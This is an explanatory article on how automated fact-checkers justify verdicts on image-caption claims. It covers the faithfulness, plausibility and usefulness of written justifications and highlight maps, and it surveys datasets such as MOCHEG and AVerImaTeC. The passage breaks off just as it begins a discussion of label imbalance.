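# Written justifications for fact-checks of image-text claims: why they were missing and how to test whether they are faithful and useful

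## What is a justification for a verdict on an image and its caption?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and telling readers why. Publishers check their own articles before printing them, and organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes check statements already in circulation. According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), checking a single claim can take a professional several hours or days. Researchers have been trying to automate parts of the process since the mid-2010s.

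Many of the claims that reach fact-checkers are image-text claims, in which an image and words make the claim together, as a photo and its caption do. An automated fact-checker gives the claim a verdict, which is a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". It may add a justification, a short text that gives the reasons for the verdict in ordinary language. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, can produce the verdict and justification together. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's move towards VLMs from purpose-built classifiers. With these models a fluent justification is easy to get, but it is much harder to establish whether it reports what led the model to its verdict and whether it helps the reader.

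Image-text claims are a large part of fact-checkers' workload. In *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) manually reviewed 9,255 fact-checked claims and marked those that contained non-text material or needed it for checking. These made up 28.68% of the claims, with images accounting for 20.07%, videos for 8.06% and audio for 0.55%. In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) worked from 135,838 fact-checks and found a far higher share, about 80% of the most recent claims in data that ran to November 2023. The two teams used different samples and different tests. Dufour and colleagues counted a claim whenever removing the picture or video would leave it incoherent, much weaker or without its apparent evidence. Neither figure measures the share of online falsehoods that use images, because both studies start from what fact-checkers chose to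 check. But even by the lower count, more than a quarter of the claims are ones that a text-only system cannot handle.

### From a post to a verdict

Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded street with the caption "City A this week." The photo is genuine, but it was taken in city B in 2019. Something similar happened after floods in Nepal in August 2026. In *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, Nicholas reported for the fact-checking desk of the news agency AAP that Facebook users were passing off AI-generated pictures and footage of floods in other countries as scenes from the disaster.

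Akhtar and colleagues divide the checking of such a post into three stages. In the first, the checker detects a claim worth checking and extracts it by stating exactly what the post claims. This is often trivial for a written statement. The flood post takes more care because city A may well be under water this week, and the photo shows a real flood. Only the combination is false, so the checker needs to extract the claim that this photo shows city A this week.

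The next stage is evidence retrieval. A reverse image search, which takes a picture and returns web pages carrying the same or a similar one, finds a 2019 news page with the photo. A second search, for the name above a shop door in the photo, finds a business listing in city B. Some systems skip this stage and work from the post alone, for instance by looking for traces of editing. They would find none in the flood photo, because nobody edited it.

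In the last stage, the system outputs the verdict "refuted" and a two-sentence justification: the photo was already online in 2019, and the shop sign in it belongs to a shop in city B. Guo and colleagues prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems do not check whether their evidence is accurate. If the news page had the wrong date, the system would repeat the error.

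Guo and colleagues regard showing only the evidence, here the retrieved pages, as a weak baseline, because a justification also has to explain how the evidence bears on the claim and what assumptions connect the two. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) gives a simple text-only example, the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. The evidence is that Brian Helgeland directed the film and that he holds only US citizenship. The justification combines these facts to conclude that the director is American, so the claim is false. In the flood case the missing step is small (a photo that was online in 2019 cannot show a flood from this week), but a reader who gets only a link to an old news page has to supply it.

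### Three ways to mislead

The flood post uses an out-of-context image, an authentic image presented as showing a different event, place or time. Akhtar and colleagues also discuss two other problems: manipulated or fabricated images, and false statements that accompany genuine images. *MMFakeBench* (2024), a test set for VLMs, uses the same three categories.

A good justification depends on the case. For a manipulated image, it has to identify the alteration or produce the original, and for an out-of-context image, it has to establish where the picture came from. A genuine photo of this week's flood in city A might also carry a caption stating that the dam operator opened the gates on purpose. The photo makes the accusation easier to believe, but it doesn't show who did what at the dam, so the justification has to draw on other evidence.

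Posts do not always fit one category. For example, a fabricated picture can have a false caption. Ai and colleagues add a separate dimension, manipulative intent, for content that is technically accurate but arranged to steer beliefs. A label such as "supported" or "refuted" describes such content poorly, so readers depend more on the written reasons.

Out-of-context images deserve the most attention of the three, at least on the evidence up to 2023. Dufour and colleagues found that false context, often with an unmodified image, was the most common form of image manipulation in the claims they annotated, and that AI-generated images were rare until spring 2023. AI-generated images are no longer rare, and the European Digital Media Observatory's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) found that 210 of 1,361 fact-checks (15%) were about content created or manipulated with AI. That count covers all kinds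 of media and a different set of fact-checkers, so we can't tell from it whether false context is still the most common form.

### Marks and words

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of justification. A system can highlight the part of the claim that misleads, such as a region of the image or a word in the caption. It can also highlight the parts of the evidence it used. For the flood post, it might draw a box around the shop sign, colour the words "city A", or underline the date on the 2019 news page. The third kind is a written explanation of the system's reasons, like those human fact-checkers write, though in 2023 Akhtar and colleagues still described written justifications for non-technical readers as undeveloped.

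*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) points out that researchers who work on language systems have no agreed definition of an explanation. Some use the word for snippets of the input, others for the smallest set of sentences that implies the verdict, and others for a change to the input that would flip the result. Using "justification" only for written reasons avoids some of this confusion.

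Akhtar and colleagues give an example of a written explanation from Snopes, which rated a popular Facebook post about the mathematician Alan Turing "Mostly True". Snopes explained that the post got most of the facts right, that there is no evidence Turing inspired Apple's logo, and that the circumstances of his death need a closer look than the post gave them. Highlighting the sentence about the logo would not tell readers that the problem is a lack of evidence. Human fact-checkers also use written explanations to admit doubt, as Akhtar and colleagues note, and this matters most when events are still unfolding.

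### Four questions about the same two sentences

We can judge the system's output on the flood post in four ways. Whether the verdict is right depends on where and when someone took the photo. Evidence support is whether the news page and the shop listing back what the two sentences state, which anyone with the links can check. Faithfulness is how accurately the sentences report what determined the model's verdict. Usefulness is how much the justification improves a reader's decisions, such as whether to share the photo. A reader may like a justification a great deal without making better decisions because of it.

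A single text can do well on any of these and badly on another. Suppose the model was trained on so many recycled flood photos that it refutes every post containing one, whatever the caption. It then writes its two sentences from the pages the search returned. The verdict is right, both sentences are true, and the evidence supports them. The justification is still unfaithful, because neither the date nor the sign influenced the verdict. The model would also have refuted the same photo with the accurate caption "City B, 2019".

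A justification can also be only partly unfaithful. Either of the stated reasons is enough to refute the post, so the model might have based its verdict on the date alone and added the sign because it made the justification read better. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies what the model did and nearly all would fail a strict pass-or-fail standard.

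Researchers have also measured the gap between evidence support and faithfulness, most clearly in text-only question answering, where models answer from retrieved passages and cite a passage for each sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has already memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the passage.

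*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested for this by copying four words of a model's own answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model now cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. On one set of questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences (14%); on three other sets, the rate ranged from about 3% to 15%. The model was small, and the added words arguably give the wrong passage some real support, so these rates do not apply to VLMs that check images. The results suggest that matching words can determine which passage a model cites,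 so even a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the source.

This topic is harder to follow because papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Wallat and colleagues observe that earlier work often used it to mean that the evidence supports the text, and many fact-checking papers do the same. Eldifrawi and colleagues use it to mean that the justification agrees with the verdict. A text that argues for "refuted" agrees with the label "refuted" however the model reached that label. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced the model.

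There is a good reason not to define a justification as evidence that supports the verdict, since a justification can be faithful without such support. Suppose the photo does show city A this week, and the shop belongs to a chain with branches in both cities. The model finds a listing for the branch in city B, concludes that the photo was taken there, and gives this reasoning as its justification. The verdict is wrong and the listing doesn't support it, but the justification is faithful, and anyone who knows the chain can use it to spot the mistake. Guo and colleagues likewise write that a good justification reflects the model's reasoning "regardless of the correctness of the verdict".

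A justification can give true and faithful reasons for a correct verdict and still not be useful. Suppose a resident of city A reads "refuted", takes it to mean that there is no flood, and ignores a warning to leave. The justification's two sentences explained that the photo was old, but not that city A could be flooding even though the post was false.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. But the highlights do not reflect how the system reached any of its answers, so users' better decisions don't prove that the explanations are faithful.

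Plausibility is how convincing a justification sounds to a person, and it is easy to mistake for any of these qualities. The sentence about the shop sign is highly plausible because it is specific and sounds like something a careful investigator would notice. It would sound just as convincing if the model had ignored the sign, or if the sign belonged to a shop somewhere else. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness (which Sun calls "utility") as complementary dimensions, and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may still not match how the model decided.

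Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons attached to it. A moderator who removes a genuine photo of city A's flood because of a confidently worded sentence about a shop sign is in much the same position.

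## What does highlighting parts of an image or caption tell a reader, and what does it leave out?

Before VLMs wrote justifications, systems that explained a verdict on an image-text claim mostly did so by highlighting parts of the image or caption. In some systems, a highlight marks what the model relied on, while in others it marks what is false or altered. The highlights look much the same either way, so a reader usually can't tell which meaning applies.

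### Marks for what the model used

The highlights that take the least computation come from attention. A model with attention turns each caption word or image patch into a list of numbers and gives each list a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then bases its verdict on the weighted average of the lists. Shading each word or patch by its weight produces a heat map with almost no extra computation. Akhtar and colleagues list several early systems that did this, mostly to highlight altered image regions. A 2021 system by Purwanto and colleagues covered captions as well.

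Gradient maps take more calculation. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used version for convolutional networks, which pass many small filters over an image. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Suppose such a network gives the flood post a score $y^c$ for the label $c$, here "refuted". Grad-CAM calculates how much $y^c$ would change if the number in each cell $(i,j)$ of a feature map rose slightly. It then averages these values over the map's $Z$ cells to get one weight per filter:

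$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}$$

A large positive weight means that the filter's responses push the score for "refuted" up. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together, and replaces negative totals with zero (the ReLU function):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM drops the cells with negative values because they probably belong to some other label. It then stretches the resulting grid, $L^c$, over the photo as a heat map. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, so a shop sign in a wide street view might fill just one.

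The same calculation works for any label, including one to which the model gave a low score. Selvaraju and colleagues added noise to a picture of a dog and a cat until a network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Grad-CAM's maps for "dog" and "cat" still located both animals. They reasonably count this as robustness, but a reader could also get a sensible-looking map for "supported" when the model had labelled the post "refuted". The map shows where support for a label would come from, and the reader needs the score to know how much support there was.

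### Marks for what is wrong

Graph-based systems represent people, places and objects as points and the relations between them as lines, then look for parts of a claim that do not fit together. One example is InfoSurgeon, which Fung and colleagues built in 2021. According to Akhtar and colleagues, it builds a graph from the text and images of a news article and links the entities to Freebase, a database of general facts. A network trained on such graphs looks for inconsistencies, and the entities and relations it flags serve as the explanation. A flagged relation is more informative than a heat map because it can be read as a statement, such as "this photo was taken in city A", but a reader still has to find out why the system flagged it.

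Other models learn to mark falsehoods from labelled examples. Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, made such examples by altering news photos and captions. They swapped the largest face in a photo for someone else's, or changed its expression, and saved the coordinates of a box around the face. They also replaced captions with ones about the same person in a different story, or reversed the sentiment of certain words, and recorded which words had changed. Their dataset, DGM4, has about 230,000 image-caption pairs, of which 152,574 are manipulated. Their model, HAMMER, outputs a real-or-fake label, the type of manipulation, a box and a set of suspicious words.

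A recent system extends this to captions that clash with the whole scene. Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026), in *MiD-VLM*, adapted a small open VLM using DGM4+, an extension of about 5,000 pairs. The system decides whether a pair is authentic, names the type of manipulation, and gives each position in the caption a score between 0 and 1. It marks the words that score above 0.3. On the authentic-or-manipulated decision, it reached an F1 of 0.968. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the flagged items were correct with how many of the correct items the system flagged.)

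The marks were less dependable. MiD-VLM marked no words in 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs (46%), yet Prasad and Chakravarthi report an F1 of 0.84 for marking words. Both figures can be right if most of the unmarked pairs had only a word or two changed, but the paper does not break down the misses. All these results come from the validation data that the team also used to choose the final version of the model, so they probably overstate its performance somewhat. Even so, a reader would often get a correct "manipulated" verdict with nothing to show where the problem is.

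### A false claim with no false pixels

Nobody altered the photo in the flood post, so a detector of altered regions should mark nothing, and a reader could easily think the photo had been approved. An attention or gradient map will highlight some part of the photo, perhaps the water or the shop sign. Highlighting the water tells the reader that the model responded to a flood, which both cities may have had. Highlighting the sign tells the reader where to look, but not that the shop is in city B, which comes from a business listing. No region of the photo shows the year.

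Marking the caption helps a little more. At best, a system like MiD-VLM would mark "City A" and "this week", showing the reader which words to doubt but not the true place or date, who established them, or whether the system had good grounds for marking those words.

It is also hard to see how a model could choose those words from the photo and caption alone. In *UNMATCH*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that compares every caption word with every image patch and keeps the best match for each. Words with no good match count against the pair. On 838 pairs that Snopes had checked, the classifier scored 69.8% on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the true and the false claims. A model that saw only the text scored 57.9%, so the comparison helps. But "this week" in the flood post would have no visual match even if the photo had been taken this morning. Li and colleagues acknowledge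 that chronology, provenance and background knowledge are not visible in the pair and that a system has to retrieve them.

Highlighting retrieved evidence gets closer, since an underlined "2019" on a news page gives the reader both a date and a source.

If someone pastes the mayor's face onto a man carrying a television out of a flooded shop, a box around the face gives readers most of what they need, because the accusation depends on that face and they can zoom in to check its edges. HAMMER's training examples closely resemble this case. The box doesn't show whose face was there before or prove that the mayor stole nothing, but readers now know that this photo isn't evidence of theft by the mayor.

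How useful a mark is therefore depends heavily on the type of claim. When the falsehood is in one part of the image, pointing to that part may be enough. In an out-of-context image, the falsehood is in how the photo relates to facts outside it. A method built for the first case can transfer badly. Prasad and Chakravarthi report that one such method, HAMMER, was 19.1% accurate on DGM4+, worse than flipping a coin, presumably because it classified most of the manipulated pairs as authentic.

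### When the marks misreport the model

Like a written justification, a highlight can be unfaithful even when it is correct about the photo.

For the models trained on labels, there is little reason to assume that the marked part determined the verdict. HAMMER and MiD-VLM both use separate output layers for the verdict and the marked part, and HAMMER produces its box at an earlier stage than its verdict. MiD-VLM's 207 blanks show that it can label a pair manipulated without locating any manipulated words. A box around the mayor's face may be correct about the photo even if the verdict came from something else, such as the wording of the caption.

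Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the verdict, but they may not show which words influenced it most. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which read text word by word, using tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. They measured each word's influence with gradients and, separately, by deleting the word and recording how far the output moved. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings of words by attention and by influence, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With gradients, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that process each word on its own. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent networks mix information between words before attention is applied, so the weight on a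 word no longer reflects that word alone.

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had put most weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights on the same review moved the output by a median of only 0.006. A heat map centred on "was" can go with the same output, so the map centred on "waste" can't fully explain why the model classified the review as negative.

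Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but object to their swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand, one review at a time, do not belong to any model that someone could train. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete alternative models to make the same predictions with different attention, and found that the weights could not be pushed as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had been. They also gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights evidently contained some information about which words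 matter. On a medical dataset about anemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention offers an explanation but not the only one. That is a fair defence of attention as a research tool, but it doesn't much help someone reading a fact-check, who will naturally take a highlighted word to be the reason for the verdict. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want faithful importance weights already have methods designed to produce them, such as gradient maps, so it is unclear why they should prefer attention. None of these experiments involved VLMs, but VLMs also mix information between words and patches over many layers, so there is no obvious reason to expect their attention maps to be more faithful.

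Gradient maps can also fail to reflect what a model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. This erases what the model learned, so a map that explained it should change completely. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomised. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together to get a sharper picture.

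In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a test image, as though the digit's shape had guided the answer. The maps that failed closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. On the flood photo, such a map would trace the shop front and the waterline whatever the model had learned.

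These results also cast doubt on an earlier finding. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people maps from two networks that had both classified an image correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, people favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Yet both methods later failed the randomisation test. The two networks had different architectures, so people may have been responding to differences between the maps that had little to do with what either network had learned.

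The test has limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time, Guided Backpropagation passed: it highlighted the right object for the trained model and produced a visibly different map for a random one. Whether a method passes depends partly on the images and the task. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), whose maps do change when the weights are randomised. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it is accurate. When Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images to see which patches affected the score, the results had a correlation of just 0.254 with Grad-CAM's maps. Of the methods they compared, only their own Guided Grad-CAM did better, at 0.261.

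### What pointing does well

Even an imperfect map can expose a mistake nobody was looking for. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine. It did well on similar images but scored only 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. A model asked to write down its reasons might well have cited a white coat instead. Similarly, if a fact-checker's maps kept highlighting water and never the caption, its developers would have reason to suspect that it refutes every flood photo, regardless of the caption.

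Highlighting can also convey things that are awkward to put into words. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers a question about an image, explains the answer in a sentence, and highlights a region of the image. When asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, it wrote that he was riding a wave, which was true but didn't explain the answer. The highlighted region made his posture obvious. For the question "Is it cloudy?", the sentence was better because it mentioned a clear blue sky, whereas a few highlighted patches of sky could have meant either answer.

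Park and colleagues then tested whether explanations help people judge the system on two tasks: answering questions about images and recognising activities such as mowing a lawn. Participants saw an image, the correct answer, an explanation and, for the first task, the question, but not the system's own answer. They had to guess whether the system had got it right, which it had in half the cases.

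| What participants saw | Questions about images | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and highlight, trained on general image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Sentence and highlight, trained on human explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The combination of highlight and sentence did best on both tasks. It is less clear how much the highlight contributed, because nobody saw a highlight alone, and the sentence-only version came from a model without the pointing component, which wrote worse sentences. On activities, judges rated 21.4% of its sentences at least as good as a human explanation, compared with 38.2% for the full system. The combination's advantage of 8.5 points on image questions and 4 points on activities therefore includes the effect of better sentences. Participants also already knew the correct answer, which made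 their task easier in one important way than a fact-check reader's.

The system uses one attention map to produce its answer and computes a second afterward to explain it. Park and colleagues compared both with regions that people had marked as the relevant evidence. On activities, the explaining map had a correlation of 0.39 with the human marks, while the answering map had 0.01. The highlights shown to readers matched the human marks much more closely than the map used to produce the answer did, which is a good reason not to treat them as a record of how the system decided. They may still have helped readers. When the system mistook an activity for vacuuming, it highlighted something that looked like a vacuum cleaner and mentioned vacuuming in its sentence, so anyone who knew the right answer could spot the error.

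Some recent fact-checkers combine marks with outside evidence. *D-SECURE* (2026) joins HAMMER, which supplies boxes and suspicious words, to DEFAME, a system that gathers evidence with web tools. A reader would rely mostly on the box to check the mayor's pasted face and mostly on the web evidence to check the flood photo. Even with the flood photo, a mark would save the reader some effort. "The shop sign belongs to a business in city B" is hard to check in a street full of signs, and a box shows which one to compare with the listing. If the box lands on a billboard instead, the reader has a reason to distrust the sentence.

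## Why were written justifications missing, and how far has that changed?

In a 2023 survey, Akhtar and colleagues described written justifications for non-technical readers as undeveloped and argued that researchers first needed benchmarks, or shared sets of test cases for comparing systems. But the same survey describes a dataset, MOCHEG, that already contained thousands of written justifications. Yao, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation*, had copied them from PolitiFact and Snopes fact-checks of the claims.

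Akhtar and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because a system checking a new claim has no fact-checking article to draw on. A journalist's paragraph is still a reasonable model answer to compare a system's text with. The bigger problem is that Yao and colleagues took the evidence from web pages the journalists had linked to. For the flood post, the collection would already contain the 2019 news page and the business listing, so the system would only have to pick them out. When the post first appears, a system has to find them on the open web without knowing whether they exist.

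### Labels without reasons

Most early systems were classifiers, which learn from inputs paired with labels. Training adjusts a classifier until its labels match those in the data, and no step requires a reason. Most of the datasets for predicting verdicts that Akhtar and colleagues list had only two labels, such as "pristine" and "falsified". Some researchers still define the task this way. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) treats it as learning a function

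$$f: (I, T, E^I, E^T) \to \hat{y}$$

where $I$ is the image, $T$ is the text of the post, and $E^I$ and $E^T$ are the results of searching with each of them. The output $\hat{y}$ is 0 for a truthful claim and 1 for misinformation. A system could do this perfectly without writing a word.

Training a classifier takes many examples, but professionals check claims slowly. Fauxtography, a dataset of real image-text claims from Snopes and Reuters, has only 1,233. Researchers built much larger datasets by creating false pairs automatically. In 2017, Jaiswal and colleagues gave Flickr photos the wrong captions to make a dataset of about 240,000 pairs, and NewsCLIPpings, from 2021, has 988,283. Nobody investigated these pairs, so they come with no human-written reasons. A pair is labeled "falsified" because a program swapped part of it. Another dataset, r/Fakeddit, labels more than a million Reddit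 posts by the forum they came from, so anything from "photoshopbattles" counts as manipulated.

A model can also get such labels right for reasons that don't help a reader. Some researchers made fakes by changing only the names or places in a caption, but NewsCLIPpings showed that these edits leave traces in the wording, so a model could catch the fakes without looking at the image. A faithful justification from that model would mention only the caption's odd wording.

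### A photo's history is hard to find

Many early datasets contained only the image and caption, which made it impossible to write a proper justification for an out-of-context image. Later datasets include outside evidence, but finding it is still difficult. *AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of real image-text claims. For about 13% of the images, a reverse image search found no page from before the claim. Software couldn't read some of the pages that the searches did find, such as Instagram posts.

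Several of the same researchers then ran a competition on the dataset and saved search results for the competitors in advance. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that reverse image searches for the test claims produced 9,717 web addresses, of which 7,814 (80%) yielded usable text. One team opened the pages in an automated browser and got 15.7% more text about the claim images. Another added a second search engine. Better engineering can therefore solve part of the problem, but it won't help when a photo has no earlier copy online.

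When the search fails, a system can still inspect the picture and describe it, but inspection alone can't establish which city the flood photo shows. Cao, Ding and colleagues built baseline systems that could choose a tool for each question, and these tended towards inspecting the picture. One did so for 30% of its questions, while the human annotators used image search for 53.9% of theirs.

### Reference texts that give away the answer

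A reference justification is a human-written text that researchers compare with a system's output. Researchers first took these from fact-checking articles for text-only claims. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used PolitiFact articles, which discuss a claim at length (904 words on average) and then summarise the reasons for the verdict in about four sentences. The paper's model selected the four sentences from the discussion that it predicted would best match the summary.

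One of the claims was that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. PolitiFact rated it half true. The discussion mentions interviews with three scientists, who said that the harm a spill does has little to do with its volume, and the summary relies on this point. The model could select the sentence only because a journalist had already interviewed the scientists. A system that does this summarisation task well might be unable to investigate a new claim.

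The summaries also reveal the verdict. Atanasova and colleagues trained one classifier on the discussions and another on the human summaries, after removing sentences that contained the label or similar words. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, the first reached a macro-F1 of 0.313 and the second 0.443. The effect is much larger in MOCHEG, which has only three labels. A classifier that read just the reference justification predicted the verdict with an F-score of 87.59%, whereas Yao and colleagues' system, which judged claims from the journalists' own evidence, reached 50.78%. A good reference justification should make the verdict obvious, but a system that receives one as input is given most of the answer.

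Conversely, a reference justification can contain facts that appear nowhere in the evidence. For a claim that revoking the permit for the Keystone pipeline would destroy 11,000 jobs, the reference text in MOCHEG cites a 2014 report that the company would need only 50 employees to maintain the pipeline. None of the background documents mentions this. A model trained to reproduce such texts learns to state things for which it has no source.

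Even a reference text without these faults is hard to score against, because a claim can have several good justifications. One person might refute the flood post with the date and another with the shop sign. Cao, Ding and colleagues asked a second group of annotators to redo 100 claims from the same fact-checking articles, and the new evidence covered only 74.7% of the original questions and answers. Researchers have not agreed on a measure that accounts for this variation. The main justification score for AVerImaTeC counted shared words in 2025, while the 2026 competition used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

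### What researchers built

The survey gives MOCHEG's size as 21,184 claims, the figure from the first version of the MOCHEG paper. A later version reports 15,601 claims, with 33,880 pieces of text evidence and 12,112 images. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) describes training, validation and test sets that add up to the smaller total, so that is the figure to use. For each claim, a system has to retrieve evidence, predict one of three verdicts and write a paragraph explaining the verdict. The reference explanation is the paragraph in the article that starts with "Our ruling" or "In sum".

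MOCHEG is multimodal, but its claims are sentences, and images appear only as evidence. For example, one claim states that a photograph shows the actor Tom Cruise sitting on top of the Burj Khalifa without a harness. The system gets that sentence and has to look for relevant images, whereas in an image-text claim the photo is part of what needs checking. The model that Yao and colleagues trained to write the justifications received the claim, the verdict and the text evidence, but no images. The survey's claim that written justifications were missing is therefore easier to accept, since the best-known dataset of them in 2023 contained no image-text claims in this sense.

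FACTIFY 3M, another dataset from 2023, breaks the justification into questions. It has about 947,000 claims and several million machine-written paraphrases and generated images (Chakraborty, Pahwa and colleagues, 2023, *A benchmark for multimodal fact verification with explainability through 5W Question-Answering*). For each verb in a claim, software generates who, what, when, where and why questions. It then compares the claim's answers with news reports and marks each answer as, for example, "verified false" or "not verifiable".

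Their example is a post about the former basketball player Magic Johnson, who has HIV. The post shows him with an intravenous line in his arm and says he came to a hospital to donate blood during the COVID-19 pandemic. The photo was taken about ten years before the pandemic. The system marks "donated blood" as false and links to articles in which Johnson denies the story. This is useful, and a reader can check each answer separately. But the questions come from the wording of the post, and none of those shown is about when the photo was taken. The design gives human fact-checkers reverse image search results, but they would have to work out the date and put the explanation together themselves.

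FACTIFY 3M also does little to supply human reasons. Many of its "support" examples are pairs of reports from two outlets that were treated as supporting each other because they covered the same event on the same day. Many of its false claims come from existing datasets. The dataset also includes heat maps that link words to regions of pictures an AI image generator made from the claims. These maps show how the generator drew the pictures, so they don't help explain a verdict on the original photo.

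AVerImaTeC is much smaller, with 1,297 claims, and comes closer to what the survey asked for. Its annotators worked in stages:

1. One annotator reads a fact-checking article and rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own.
2. A second turns the article's reasoning into questions and answers. The sources have to predate the claim, which excludes the article itself.
3. A third, who has not seen the article, reads only the claim and the questions and answers, then gives a verdict and writes the justification.

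If the second and third annotators disagree on the verdict, the evidence probably has a gap. Other annotators then revise and recheck it, and the team discards any claim whose verdicts still conflict. After these checks and the removal of unsuitable articles and claims, 1,297 claims remained from an initial 2,353 articles.

One claim shows a photo of Kamala Harris with a caption that says she is with her parents and is not a black American. The answers to the fact-checking questions show that the photo dates from 2016, that her mother died in 2009, and that the couple beside her were supporters at a charity gala. Other answers describe her Jamaican and Indian heritage. No single answer explains the whole verdict, so the justification combines them. The dates and the couple's identity show that she is not with her parents, and her heritage contradicts the rest of the caption.

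This procedure meets much of the survey's objection, but not all of it. The person who writes the justification never sees the fact-checking article, and the evidence was available before the claim. However, the second annotator already knows how the case was solved. It is easy to ask whether Harris's parents were alive in 2016 after reading the answer, but a system has to generate that question without it. For about 5% of claims, the team also had only the date of the fact-checking article, which may be a few days later than the claim. And the annotators excluded claims that involved manipulated images, so AVerImaTeC has no justifications for cases like the mayor's pasted face.

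Other recent datasets draw on finished fact-checking articles. *RW-Post* (2025) starts from 13,000 Snopes articles and links the steps of their reasoning to specific evidence. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims, which helps with the heavy bias towards English. But it classes only 9% of the French claims and 11.5% of the German ones as image claims, fewer than 900 in total.

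In their pipeline, a language model reads the full fact-checking article and sorts its evidence into six categories, such as expert testimony, official records and eyewitness accounts. A model then writes a justification from the claim, the journalists' verdict and the extracted evidence. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues stress that they did not use the models as fact-checkers. The method makes sense for organising what journalists found. But the survey's objection applies in full if the justifications are used to train a system that has to investigate new claims, because both the evidence and the verdict come from an article that would not exist yet.

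### Nearly everything is refuted

AVerImaTeC's labels are very uneven:

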